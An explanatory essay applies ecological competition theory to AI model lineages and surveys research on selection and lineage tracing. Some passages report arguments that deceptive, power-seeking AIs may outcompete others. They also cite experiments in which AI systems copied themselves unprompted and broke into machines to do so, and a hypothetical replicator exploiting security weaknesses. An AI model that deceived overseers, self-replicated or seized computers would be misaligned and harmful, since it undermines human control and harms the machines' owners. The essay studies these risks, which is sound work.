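# Competitive exclusion and coexistence among AI lineages

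## What would it mean for one AI lineage to displace another?

Competitive exclusion occurs when one competitor displaces all others that depend on the same limited resource in the same way. The opposite outcome is stable coexistence, in which each competitor recovers when it becomes rare. Ecologists worked out both ideas for organisms over the past century, but the competitors don't have to be alive. The mathematics requires populations that multiply and a limit that keeps them from all multiplying forever, and AI models now meet at least those conditions.

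An AI model is stored as a file of numbers called weights, which a developer sets by training. An operator can copy the file, load it onto chips in a data centre and run it. Each running copy is called an instance, and many instances can run from the same weights at once. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites a report by OpenAI that the company ran roughly 10,000 AI agents concurrently on a single mathematical problem in September 2026.

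Models also have descendants. A developer may train an old model further, train a new one on the outputs of another (distillation), or reuse a training recipe that worked. A lineage is a line of models, together with their instances, in which weights, recipe or behaviour pass from earlier models to later ones. Anthropic's Claude models would usually count as one lineage and OpenAI's GPT models as another, though people can draw the boundaries differently.

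Copying a model's file costs almost nothing, but each running instance occupies chips, uses electricity and needs someone to pay for it, usually a customer with a task. A resource here is something that a lineage needs in order to multiply and run, and whose use leaves less of it for others. Compute, energy, paying tasks and capital all qualify. Lo and Zhao point out that this process requires no intention to reproduce. A lineage grows when operators start more instances of it than they shut down.

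### Two species in a tube

The best-known case of displacement comes from Georgy Gause, in *The Struggle for Existence* (1934). Mühlbauer, Schulze and colleagues (2020), in *gauseR*, count his experiments among the earliest and clearest tests of the mathematical theory. Gause put 20 *Paramecium aurelia* and 20 *Paramecium caudatum*, two species of single-celled animal that eat bacteria, together into five cubic centimetres of salt solution. Their food was one species of bacterium, which could not multiply in that solution. Every day he spun the tube, drew off the old liquid and poured in a fresh mixture, which returned the food to the same level and kept waste from building up. He also took out a tenth of the culture each day, counted the animals in it and threw them away.

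Alone, both species throve. On the weaker of his two food mixtures *P. aurelia* levelled off at 105 units of volume and *P. caudatum* at 64. Together they used up all the available food by the fifth day, and from then on one could gain only what the other lost. The appendix of *The Struggle for Existence* prints the raw counts per half cubic centimetre, each an average over two tubes:

| Day | *P. aurelia* | *P. caudatum* | Share of *P. caudatum* |
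|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 67% |
| 2 | 29 | 20 | 41% |
| 3 | 66 | 25 | 27% |
| 8 | 162 | 21 | 11% |
| 12 | 276 | 12 | 4% |
| 16 | 220 | 0 | 0% |

People often use "displacement" for a falling share, a falling number and extinction without distinguishing them, but the table shows each separately. Between day 1 and day 3, the share of *P. caudatum* fell by more than half while its number tripled. After that its number fell too. It disappeared from the count only around day 16, and a few survivors could have been missed even then, because each sample was a tenth of the tube. In an earlier series, on a different salt medium, *P. caudatum* declined steeply from 124 per sample on day 8 to 20 on day 25, but it was not yet extinct when the record stopped.

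A lineage's share also depends on the unit of counting. In that earlier series, *P. caudatum* made up 36% of the animals on day 8 but 59% of the living volume, because its cells are much larger. Anyone who compares a lineage of small models with a lineage of large ones must likewise choose between counting instances and measuring the compute they occupy.

### What the exclusion principle assumes

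Hardin (1960), in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle*, stated the general claim in four words, "Complete competitors cannot coexist", and remarked that all four are ambiguous. It means that if two populations that do not interbreed occupy the same niche in the same territory, and one multiplies even slightly faster than the other, the slower one will ultimately die out. Hardin thought the difference in speed hardly needed stating as a condition, since no two real rates are ever exactly equal.

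He illustrated it with an imaginary bank that has two depositors and pays the first 2% compound interest and the second 2.01%. Whenever their joint funds reach two million dollars, the bank seizes one million, taking from each in proportion to their holdings. Eventually the second depositor has everything. The argument is sound, but the process can take a very long time. If the two start equal and the interest is annual, the second depositor needs about 46,900 years to reach 99% of the money.

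The principle therefore rests on four assumptions, some of which Hardin did not state. One is that the same factor limits all the competitors. Clark, Shoemaker and colleagues (2025) describe how this point was generalised in *A practical guide to characterising ecological coexistence*. In a large class of models, the number of species that stably coexist at equilibrium cannot exceed the number of limiting factors. Food, predators and differences between places can all be limiting factors. The tube experiments support this. In one, shown in Macmillan's textbook figure *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?*, *P. caudatum* coexisted with a third species, *P. bursaria*, which fed mainly on yeast.

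Conditions must also stay constant enough that the same competitor keeps the advantage. The bank's interest rates never change. In the tubes, *P. aurelia* owed much of its success to its resistance to the waste products of the bacterium used as food, and Gause reports that without this bacterium *P. caudatum* multiplied faster.

The same-territory condition requires the populations to be mixed, so that every individual faces the same competition. For AI lineages, this would mean that any customer can switch to any model and any chip can run any model. A lineage whose home market shuts out foreign rivals does not meet this condition.

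Displacement can also be slow. Stevenson (2022), in *Competitive Exclusion in an Artificial Foraging Ecosystem*, simulated foragers that compete for one replenishing resource and differ only in how readily they breed. In a constant environment, the faster breeder always displaced the slower one. But with an eightfold difference in the chance of reproducing, the slower type still lasted 654 generations on average, and with a difference of about fivefold it lasted 1,223. If the environment changes on a similar timescale, displacement may never be complete.

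Ecologists objected to the principle almost immediately. Hardin conceded that nobody can test it in isolation. If two similar species persist side by side, someone who believes the principle concludes that they must differ in some unnoticed way and looks for the difference. He compared this to Newton's first law, which nobody can test in isolation either, because no body in the universe is free of forces. A reply in *Science* that August, *Competitive Exclusion* (1960), called the principle a trite maxim that might lead people to neglect evidence. The objection seems right against anyone who uses the principle as a forecast. It has less force against the conditional version, which requires finding out whether the four assumptions hold. Whether they hold for AI lineages is an open question that the principle itself cannot settle.

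### The equations and the invasion test

The mathematics behind all this goes back to Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra. Write N₁ and N₂ for the numbers of two competitors, b₁ and b₂ for the rates at which they multiply when there is plenty of room, and K₁ and K₂ for the largest number of each that the environment can carry alone. Then, in the form that Gause used:

dN₁/dt = b₁N₁ × (K₁ − N₁ − αN₂) / K₁

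dN₂/dt = b₂N₂ × (K₂ − N₂ − βN₁) / K₂

Each population grows at its own rate, multiplied by the fraction of its places that neither its own members nor its rivals have filled. The coefficient α is the number of competitor 1's places that one individual of competitor 2 takes up, and β is the reverse. Both coefficients are zero if the competitors use entirely different resources, and close to one if they use the same resource in the same way.

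The invasion test predicts which competitors survive by checking whether each can grow from very low numbers when the other is established. Suppose competitor 1 has filled the environment, so that N₁ = K₁, and a few individuals of competitor 2 arrive. Competitor 2 grows only if K₂ > βK₁. Likewise, competitor 1 can grow from low numbers against an established competitor 2 only if K₁ > αK₂. If both conditions hold, the two coexist stably. If only one holds, the competitor that can grow from low numbers excludes the other. If neither holds, whichever was established first keeps the other out.

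Whether a small disadvantage eliminates a lineage depends on the coefficients α and β. Suppose the available compute can run 1,000 instances of lineage 1 or 990 of lineage 2. If α and β are both one, lineage 2 dies out because its capacity is 1% lower. If both are one half, because the lineages partly serve different tasks, they coexist at about 673 instances of lineage 1 and 653 of lineage 2. It is harder to say how different two real lineages would have to be to coexist.

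Gause estimated α and β from the food each species ate, as 1.64 and 0.61. Because 1.64 × 64 is almost exactly 105 and 0.61 × 105 is almost exactly 64, under the equations alone a rare *P. caudatum* in a tube full of *P. aurelia* would neither grow nor shrink. *P. aurelia* had the advantage because Gause removed a tenth of the culture every day. Each removal opened some room, and *P. aurelia* refilled it faster, with a growth coefficient of 1.12 a day against 0.79. If a steady loss of 10% a day is added to both equations, a rare *P. caudatum* shrinks by about 3% a day, while a rare *P. aurelia* among *P. caudatum* grows by about 4%. So in a full environment, one population replaces another only through turnover. AI lineages have plenty of turnover, since operators stop and start instances all the time.

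In models of this kind, the test is decisive for two competitors but weaker for many. Clark and colleagues warn that a large community may not persist even if every species in it can grow when rare.

A competitor that passes an invasion test usually does so because of negative frequency dependence, which means that it does better when rare and worse when common. *Negative frequency dependent selection unites ecology and evolution* (Christie and McNickle, 2023) gives the example of an orchid that comes in yellow and purple and offers its pollinators no nectar. Insects learn to link the colour they meet most often with the missing reward, so the rarer colour gets more visits. The effect can be too weak to keep both types. If one type multiplies faster when it is most common than the other does when it is rarest, it still takes over. In the invented case above, with α and β both at one half,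 lineage 2 survives if the compute could support more than 500 of its instances alone, but dies out if it could support only 400.

Christie and McNickle also stress that coexistence differs from co-occurrence. Several companies selling models in the same year proves only co-occurrence, because one of those models may be disappearing from the market.

### A falling share, a falling number and extinction

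Suppose two AI lineages start with 100,000 instances each, and one grows by 10% a month and the other by 9%. The ratio of the faster lineage to the slower one is multiplied by 1.10/1.09 each month, an increase of a little over 0.9%. The faster lineage has a 99% share when that ratio reaches 99, which takes ln 99 / ln(1.10/1.09), or about 503 months (42 years), with both lineages growing throughout.

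Now fix the ceiling. Suppose there is compute for 200,000 instances in total, already in use, and that each month the operators cut any excess in proportion to the lineages' sizes, as the bank does with its depositors. The shares follow exactly the same path as before. The slower lineage's numbers do not:

| Month | Share of the slower lineage | Its instances, no ceiling | Its instances, fixed ceiling |
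|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 12 | 47% | 281,000 | 94,500 |
| 60 | 37% | 17.6 million | 73,300 |
| 120 | 25% | 3.1 billion | 50,100 |
| 503 | 1% | 6.7 × 10²³ | 2,000 |

The last entry in the third column is unrealistic because no supply of chips or electricity would let both lineages keep up such growth for 42 years, which is a reason to take ceilings seriously. Under the fixed ceiling, the slower lineage shrinks from the first month but takes about 1,337 months, or 111 years, to drop below a single instance. A wider gap in growth rates shortens these times. With monthly growth rates of 10% and 5%, the faster lineage reaches a 99% share after 99 months.

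In practice, the ceiling on total capacity changes, and while it rises, a lineage can lose share for a long time without shrinking in number. In this example, if total capacity grows by more than about 0.9% a month (roughly 12% a year), the slower lineage's number of instances never falls, even as its share approaches zero. An owner who tracks only the number of instances would not notice the loss of share.

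An AI lineage with no running instances can also come back, unlike a *Paramecium* population that has died out in a test tube. Its weights may survive as a file on a disk, as a plant survives in dormant seed, and anyone who has the file and can pay for the chips can run it again. The lineage is permanently extinct only if nobody keeps the weights or the means to recreate them.

If the same limit constrains the growth of all lineages, whoever controls the fastest-growing one could come to control nearly all the work that AI does, and much of the power that goes with it. That power is more likely to stay spread among many owners if several lineages can each recover after becoming rare, though a single owner might control more than one lineage.

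## Do AI lineages compete under natural selection, or do people choose the winners?

Gause removed a tenth of his animals every day without choosing which ones, whereas AI companies choose which models to train, sell and shut down, and customers choose which to pay for. One could therefore doubt that ecological theory applies to AI lineages at all.

Competitive exclusion doesn't require evolution. One unchanging lineage can displace another, whether the loser stops growing because food is short or because a purchasing manager rejects it. Natural selection still matters because, if lineages inherit changes and the more successful changes spread, the growth rates and coefficients in the Lotka–Volterra equations will shift during the competition. If people direct those changes, their preferences will determine how different the lineages become.

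### The Darwinian requirements

A population evolves by natural selection if its members reproduce, differ in ways their offspring inherit, and leave more or fewer offspring because of those differences. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, trace the usual minimal definition to the biologist Richard Lewontin.

AI models depend heavily on people to reproduce: operators copy their weights, and developers train their successors. Hintze (2026) argues in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that this dependence does not disqualify them, since a virus needs a host cell to supply all its replication machinery. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* even argues from simulations that selection can act on a population whose members never reproduce.

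Heritable variation is less consistent among AI models. Two instances of the same weights are identical, so there is no difference between them for selection to act on. Variation enters when a developer builds a successor or fine-tunes a model by training it further on a narrower set of data. In organisms with complex cells, mutation typically changes no more than one DNA letter in ten billion per generation, whereas AI developers make large, deliberate changes and borrow from their rivals. Boudry and Friederich argue that this borrowing mixes the lines of descent, and that the more they mix, the less natural selection explains.

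The last requirement is the easiest to meet, because people run some models far more than others. Current AI therefore satisfies the minimal definition. Dogs also satisfy it and have not taken over from people, so meeting the definition does not imply that AI will. Since 2023 the debate has mostly been about who or what does the selecting.

### Who does the selecting?

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition among companies and among states will determine which AIs spread, whatever their designers intend. If one company tells its agents never to break the law and a rival tells its agents not to get caught, the rival's agents have more options and will generally do better. Companies that refuse to use such agents lose ground, and companies with less capable designs copy more capable ones. Hendrycks expects AIs that deceive people and seek power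 to outcompete others, even if nobody wants that result.

This argument concerns the exclusion of traits more than of lineages. If every company copies the ruthless design, that design displaces its alternatives, but a dozen companies' lineages might all survive with it. Hendrycks does describe a single winner in a hopeful scenario that he considers highly improbable. A careful laboratory finds the recipe for human-level AI and sells it at a reasonable price, which discourages others from developing their own.

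In the April 2023 Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen complained that the paper contained no actual model, although evolutionary biology and economics have many. He wanted a model to include people reproducing and recommending the AIs that please them, at least in the early days, and to allow for contracts that reward an AI for good work. He suspected that most people do not look for ruthlessness when they hire an assistant.

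Boudry and Friederich make a longer argument from much the same observation. Biologists usually call a population domesticated when people control its reproduction. By that criterion present AI is domesticated, since people decide which systems to develop, approve and release. Breeders have selected many dogs for meekness and obedience, and they kill or stop breeding the ones that attack people. Domesticated AI could still be dangerous, because an army could breed AIs for killing as some people breed dogs for fighting. Fierce competition, for its part, can lead to greater safety. Airlines competed for passengers who cared a great deal about safety, and flying became safer, with help from regulators. Boudry and Friederich accept Hendrycks's conclusion only if AIs "go feral", copying themselves and competing for computing time and money without human supervision.

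If that is true today, an AI lineage's niche is largely what buyers and developers want. Two lineages can coexist because a hospital pays for caution and a games studio pays for speed. Such a niche can disappear as soon as the buyers change their minds.

The formal model arrived three years after Cowen asked for it. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, places AI programs on an endlessly branching tree. Each program m designs its own successors, and Qₙₘ is the probability that it produces program n. People control a separate quantity, the program's fitness fₘ, which is the amount of compute they allocate to its descendants. If yₙ(t) is the amount of program n in generation t, then

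yₙ(t+1) = Σₘ Qₙₘ fₘ yₘ(t)

In the long run, what counts is the growth of a program's whole line of descent. Start with one unit of program n and let Zₙ(s) be the total amount of its descendants after s generations. The lineage exponent, gₙ, is the average factor by which the line multiplies per generation:

gₙ = lim Zₙ(s)^(1/s) as s → ∞

When two lineages make up the whole population and both exponents exist, the one with the higher exponent takes over, so the lineage that is more popular now may not be the one that wins. In an invented example, lineage A triples in its first generation and then grows 1.5-fold in each later one, while lineage B doubles every generation. A leads for two generations, but B overtakes it in the third and makes up about 90% of the population by the tenth.

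Harris calls the general process "winnowing". If all the exponents exist and each generation contains a single program with the highest one, everything in the far future descends from that program. This is competitive exclusion, even though people fully control the compute. But the result depends heavily on the model's assumptions, including that a program's fitness is the same whether the program is rare or common. Under that assumption, two lineages can coexist only if their exponents tie or if growth keeps fluctuating without settling. Customers with different needs would break the assumption, because a lineage that served one group especially well could keep that group's money however small its overall share.

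Human control of compute doesn't ensure that people get what they want, either. Average fitness may not rise over time, though Harris proves that it converges on the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper bound and every AI has the same fixed chance of leaving a "locked" copy of itself. If deception makes an AI look more useful than it is, selection favours deception along with real usefulness. Allocating compute by objective tests instead of human impressions could reduce that risk.

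### Breeders and ecosystems

An April 2026 paper in *PNAS* by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguishes two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes.

These two scenarios correspond closely to domestication and going feral, so the disagreement is about how long the breeder scenario can last. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* gives two reasons to doubt that it is stable. Farmers bred animals for traits that did not help them escape, whereas developers select AIs for cognitive ability, which might help AIs do so. Any imperfect control also selects for AIs that evade it, just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

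Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* quotes another of their objections, which bears directly on coexistence. The three authors argue that anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model, one whose weights are public, and that users, hobbyists and competitors all help determine which versions spread, so the process looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry thinks it looks like husbandry as people have usually practised it, since thousands of farmers and dog owners, each with their own purposes, produced crop varieties and breeds without any central programme. Having many selectors with different tastes makes it less likely that one type of AI wins everywhere.

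Boudry seems right on that point, provided that buyers' tastes differ. If buyers all follow the same ranking, they act as a single breeder. A breeder's criteria can also be very narrow. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite their own code, success on two sets of programming problems largely determines which agents produce offspring. Boudry counts this as breeding because people set the problems.

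A loss of human control would not necessarily leave only one lineage either. In Tierra, a digital environment where programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, parasites evolved, and so did parasites of parasites. Selection there also depended on how common each type was. A parasite that needs its hosts to survive cannot permanently displace all of them. People would have less reason to welcome this kind of coexistence. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research warns that efficient self-replicating systems would eventually divert resources that humans need.

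Boudry condensed the essay into a comment in *PNAS*, *Domesticated, not feral*. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered in July with *Reply to Boudry* (2026), stressing that breeders can judge a complex AI only by what it does, and so may miss a rare but catastrophic fault. They also cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit prompt, and others in which models broke into machines to do so. They conceded that this copying was not yet a result of evolution, but thought it opened the way to an ecosystem scenario.

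Boudry replied in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders selected dogs for thousands of years without knowing anything about their genes. He added that a deployed model gains no descendants by deceiving anyone, but this claim seems too strong. If users prefer a model that flatters or misleads them, its developer earns more from it and has a reason to keep the trait in its successors, which is the feedback in Harris's model. The two sides are closer on policy, and Boudry endorses the proposed ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

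*Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) proposed a list of things to measure that would make the scenarios easier to tell apart. An auditor would check whether a system can start new instances by itself, whether prompts, memories, tools or other components persist from one version to the next, and whether the system can rewrite them. The auditor would also look for any reward or market that favours some variants, and for access to outside resources such as cloud computers. Rana and Singh also want developers to keep lineage records so that a regulator could trace which systems descend from which.

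### Can a language model evolve without a breeder?

Hintze approached the question experimentally in November 2026, and found that the answer depends on how the model reproduces:

| How the model reproduces | What its offspring inherit | Where variation comes from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| It copies its weight file | The exact weights | Nowhere | Replicates but cannot evolve |
| It writes out a program that trains a new model | The program's text | Errors in writing the text | Evolves, in very small models |
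| It copies its weights and mutates the copy | Altered weights | Random changes to the weights | Dies out, stops mutating or stalls |
| It teaches a new model from its own output | The program's text and part of its knowledge | Errors in writing the text | Passes on the text well, the knowledge poorly |
| It copies its weights and fine-tunes the copy | The weights and a set of training texts | Changes to those texts | Not tested |

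Copying the weight file takes fewer resources than any other way of reproducing a model, but it rules out evolution because every offspring is identical to its parent. Two lineages of exact copies can still compete, as Hardin's two depositors do, but neither would improve.

In the second method, the inherited text, or genome, is a short program that a large model wrote. When the program runs, it trains a tiny language model to reproduce the program's text. The tiny model then generates that text from a fixed prompt, and the computer runs the output, including any errors, which are the mutations. Hintze's software applied the same rules to every organism and never inspected or edited a genome.

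The first organisms copied themselves exactly about 70% of the time, and every mutation in the other copies was fatal. One mutation changed the name of the file where the new model should have been saved, so the software could not find the model. Hintze therefore added 48 lines that jointly set the model's size and how it trains, where an error would change the design slightly rather than break it. The new ancestor was deliberately made to copy itself inaccurately, and only about 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies.

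A population of 100 such organisms then competed for places in the next generation. Each could use 40 trillion arithmetic operations, which had to cover its own training and one trillion operations for every offspring. The offspring went into a common pool, and a random draw from it filled the 100 places.

Two mutations spread through the population. The first enlarged the model, which made training take more computation and cut the number of offspring from 24 to 21, but 12 of the 21 were exact copies, compared with 2 of the ancestor's 24. The second raised the learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training), and its carrier produced 25 offspring, 21 of them exact copies. Over 16 generations, average copy fidelity (the fraction of offspring identical to their parent) rose from 5.5% to 92%. All 88 organisms that could still reproduce carried both mutations.

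That is competitive exclusion on a small scale, with one line of descent filling all the working places. It happened in a single population, which nearly failed at the start. Only 7 to 12 of the 100 organisms could reproduce in generations 1 to 3, so luck probably affected which line survived.

In an earlier run, Hintze drew parents in proportion to their replication speed, measured by how little computation their training took, regardless of whether their offspring worked. A mutant that had damaged its own settings barely trained its model, so it was extremely fast and took 99 of the 100 parent draws in generation 17. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the population died out in generation 18. A company that chose models on price alone might make a similar mistake, though it could go back to a saved copy of an earlier model.

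Selection also maintains only the traits it acts on. To see what happens to the others, Hintze followed three single lines of descent with extra material in their genomes. One carried the controls for a simple game, catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones. Selection on the score alone took it from chance level to perfect play in 107 steps. A mutation that doubled the resources needed for copying persisted, because nothing selected against it. Another line carried 100 facts that played no part in selection. After 300 steps, 26 of them contained errors, and the line could answer only 84 of the 100 questions about them. The third carried a short story, while selection favoured efficient, accurate copying. The resources needed for each copy fell more than 20,000-fold, but the story lost its title and shrank from 2,141 bytes to 1,282.

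If larger models behave the same way, a lineage that survives by doing one kind of task could gradually lose its ability to do others. Lineages in different niches would then diverge further and compete less.

Mutating the copied weights directly avoids the computation that training requires. Hintze started 400 populations this way, 100 at each of four mutation rates, and had them play the same game. Their scores rose from 50% to only 57–60% on average. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out as harmful mutations accumulated. Twelve survived because two stray characters turned the instruction that mutates the weights into a comment, which the computer ignores, so every later copy was exact. Exact copiers lose no offspring to fatal mutations, so selection favours them until no variation is left to select from. Hintze tried to prevent this by giving exact copies a fitness of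 zero, but all 80 populations run under that rule died out.

These organisms had between about 10,000 and 1.2 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, and could do little besides reproduce. For a more realistic test, Hintze used Qwen3-0.6B, which has 600 million parameters and is still among the smallest pre-trained language models. It trained a child on two billion tokens (word fragments) of its own output, which took about two days on a rented data-centre chip. The child reproduced the genome almost perfectly but recovered only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing on standard tests. Raising a population of 100 better-trained children would take about four and a half years on one consumer graphics card. Qwen3-0.6B also could not have written its own genome. The smallest model that managed to write one had 27 billion parameters.

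People already copy the weights of open-weight models and fine-tune the copies, a method Hintze left untested. They choose the training data and which results to keep. So for capable models, Boudry's picture of many breeders fits the evidence better than an ecosystem does, and the number of lineages that survive depends heavily on how much the breeders' wishes differ. This may not hold for very small models. Hintze thinks a cheap replicator selected to exploit a security weakness is already within reach, and such a lineage would compete for poorly secured computers without needing customers.

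## What counts as a separate lineage?

Gause's two species did not interbreed, so every organism in his tubes belonged to one or the other. AI models are harder to sort because their weights, training recipes and behaviour can each pass to different successors, and people also group models by developer or brand. The number of lineages in a market, and so whether one has displaced the rest, depends on which grouping an observer uses.

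The choice of unit often changes which models are grouped together. Alibaba's Qwen2 and Qwen3 share a brand and a developer, but *ABLE* (2026), which maps models by their behaviour, places them on different branches, with Qwen2 nearer to Meta's Llama models. Several developers copied the design of Llama 2 but trained their models from scratch. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) counts seven such models, including Yi and OpenLLaMA, as unrelated to Llama 2 because they inherited none of its weights.

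### What fine-tuning, merging and distillation pass on

Fine-tuning starts from a copy of an existing model's weights. A developer shows the copy examples of the desired behaviour, measures the probability it assigns to each correct answer, adjusts the weights to raise that probability, and repeats. The new weights may barely differ from the old ones. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that Nous-Hermes, a fine-tuned version of Llama-2-7b, has a cosine similarity of 0.9998 with its parent, where 1 would mean that the two sets of weights were exactly proportional.

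A fine-tuned model inherits most of its parent's abilities, and its faults too. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe et al., 2026) cites evidence that hostile prompts designed against a base model work better on its fine-tuned descendants than prompts designed against unrelated models. Each fine-tuned model has one parent, and a parent can have many children, so repeated fine-tuning produces a tree.

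Merging combines the weights of several models, usually ones that developers have fine-tuned from the same base. For each weight, a common method computes

W = B + λ₁(W₁ − B) + λ₂(W₂ − B) + …

Here B is the value in the base, W₁ and W₂ are the values in the fine-tuned models, and each λ sets how much of that model's change to keep. If the base has 0.50, the two fine-tuned models have 0.60 and 0.54, and both λs are one half, the merged value is 0.57. The merged model has two parents, so the family diagram is no longer a tree.

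Distillation passes on a model's behaviour but not its weights. A developer sends prompts to a teacher model, stores the answers, and fine-tunes a student model on the prompts and answers. Even a few examples can leave a trace of the teacher in the student. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) could identify the teacher of a small student trained on only 32 examples.

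If the student started from fresh random weights, Thakur and Khoury would classify it as unrelated to its teacher, however similar the two models' answers are. If it started from an existing model, its weights descend from that model and part of its behaviour descends from the teacher. Distillation can also carry traits out of a lineage whose owner keeps the weights secret, because a developer needs only the teacher's answers.

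### Families on Hugging Face

Most of the evidence on inheritance between models comes from Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected records of 1.86 million models there and linked each to any parent its uploader had named. The family of IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, contained 147 models and spanned five generations.

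To measure resemblance, they compared the models' metadata, which are short records that list the licence, languages, task and other labels. They counted the terms in each record, gave rarer terms more weight, and calculated how similar the resulting lists were. They used only fine-tuning links for this part.

Models from the same family resembled each other more than random pairs did, but siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. Random mutation would produce the reverse, because two sets of changes separate a pair of siblings and only one separates a child from its parent. Developers must therefore be making similar changes to the same parent. Some of this similarity may come from fine-tuning tools, which often write part of a model's description automatically.

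The changes also had consistent directions. About 15% of fine-tuned models had a different licence from their parent, usually a more permissive one, even where the parent's terms may have forbidden the change. Models that listed many languages tended to have descendants that listed only English. A child's documentation was about half as long as its parent's. The declared task changed in 23% of cases, and 95% of those changes followed a single ordering of tasks in which, for example, translation came before text generation.

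These are changes in labels, so they are better evidence of what developers do with models than of what the weights retain. The number of families also depends on how a family is defined. Laufer and colleagues count two sizes of Qwen1.5 as separate families because neither descends from the other's weights, although one company trained both, presumably with much the same recipe.

### Recovering undeclared ancestry

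*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) reports that fewer than 30% of the models on Hugging Face have a listed parent. For the rest, an investigator has to infer ancestry from the models themselves.

The most direct way to tell whether one model descends from another is to compare their weights. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) first measures the distance between every pair of models, because a child's weights usually stay close to its parent's. To find the direction of descent, it measures how many extreme values the weights contain, a number that tends to fall during fine-tuning. An algorithm then picks the tree that best fits both measurements. On a test set of fully fine-tuned image models, it identified 94% of the parent-child links with the correct direction. The method assumes that each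 model has a single parent and that the investigator knows which kind of training each model went through.

Merges need a different approach. Each weight in a merged model is roughly a weighted sum of its parents' weights, so Bin Adil and Aamir could solve for the proportions. For Monarch-7B, they recovered proportions of 0.37, 0.35 and 0.29 for the three parents, close to the 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 its creator had published. This works only if the investigator already has a list of possible parents. In a separate test on a small sample of 13 models with documented ancestry, they picked the right parent out of eight candidates every time and raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons.

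Such evidence can be disputed. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported that a pattern in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE correlated at 0.927 with the same pattern in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Unrelated models typically score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's. Such disputes are hard to settle partly because relatedness comes in degrees. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) separates models of independent origin, models from the same series and models with a shared base.

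Comparing weights cannot reveal distillation, and outsiders cannot compare the weights of closed models, so an alternative is to compare outputs. In *PhyloLM*, Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) borrowed a method from population genetics, treating each prompt as a gene and each possible continuation as a variant of that gene. The method produces a tree that places models close together if they often continue the same prompts in the same way. The trees for 111 open and 45 closed models largely matched the known families, but they have no root, so they do not show which model came first. Models can also produce similar outputs for reasons other than shared ancestry. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) therefore checks whether two models agree on the next token more often than unrelated models built for similar purposes do.

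Ogawa and colleagues' method, published in November 2026, determines which model descends from which without access to the weights. It requires the probabilities that a model assigns to given answers, which some services provide. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a base model on arithmetic to make model A, then fine-tunes A on translation to make model B. B assigns higher probabilities than A only to the correct answers in the translation data, but it assigns higher probabilities than the base to the correct answers in both datasets. This pattern identifies A, not the base, as B's parent.

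For a candidate parent f and a model m, let δ be the average gain in the log-probability of the correct answers to one task, going from f to m. The score is

s(f → m) = δ₁ − max(δ₂, |δₘᵢₙ|)

where δ₁ and δ₂ are the largest and second-largest gains across all tasks and δₘᵢₙ is the smallest, which is negative if m does worse than f on some task. A true parent should produce one large gain and almost no other change, and so a high score. An algorithm then finds the tree with the highest total score.

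Ogawa and colleagues tested this on 25 trees of seven or nine models. With the original training examples, the method found the right parent for 74% of models, against 62% for a simpler comparison of outputs. With new examples of the same tasks, the figures fell to 56% and 51%, and the gap between the two methods was small given how much results varied between trees. Guessing would be right about 17% of the time in a seven-model tree. The test assumed a known base model, a complete list of tasks, no missing models and no merges. Comparing weights recovered every link in the same trees, but not which model in each link was the parent, so weights are the better evidence when they are available.

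Rawat and colleagues test for distillation by measuring how much more probability a student model assigns to a teacher's answers than an earlier version of the student did. The earlier version serves as a baseline because some answers are easy for any model to predict. In tests on seven public models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model by the Chinese company DeepSeek, the method picked the right teacher out of ten candidates every time. It failed in all seven cases when they had only R1's final answers, without the reasoning that led to them. This seriously limits the method, because many closed models hide their reasoning.

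### A name can outlive its design

Biologists usually treat species' traits as fixed when studying how one species displaces another, but a lagging AI lineage can change. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, model two lineages after a permanent change in their environment. Only one already behaves in the way that now brings the fastest growth.

Under Darwinian evolution, neither lineage changes its behaviour, so the population adapts only as the fitter lineage replaces the lagging one. That can take arbitrarily long if the fitter lineage starts out very rare. Under Lamarckian evolution, the lagging lineage learns and passes on what it learns. In each generation it closes a fraction λ of the gap between its behaviour and the best behaviour, which leaves (1 − λ)ᵗ of the gap after t generations. Under agent-directed evolution, the lagging lineage also generates several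 variants of itself and keeps the best one before it learns, so the gap closes even faster.

As the gap in growth rates closes, the faster lineage stops displacing the slower one. In the earlier example, two equally large lineages grew by 10% and 5% a month, and the slower one's share fell to 1%. If the slower one instead halves the difference in growth rates every month, its share settles at about 48%.

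In Lo and Zhao's model, the lagging lineage learns from its environment. An AI developer can also learn from the winner, by distilling its model or copying its recipe. The developer may then keep its name and market share while the winner's design displaces its own, so anyone who counts brands will see coexistence.

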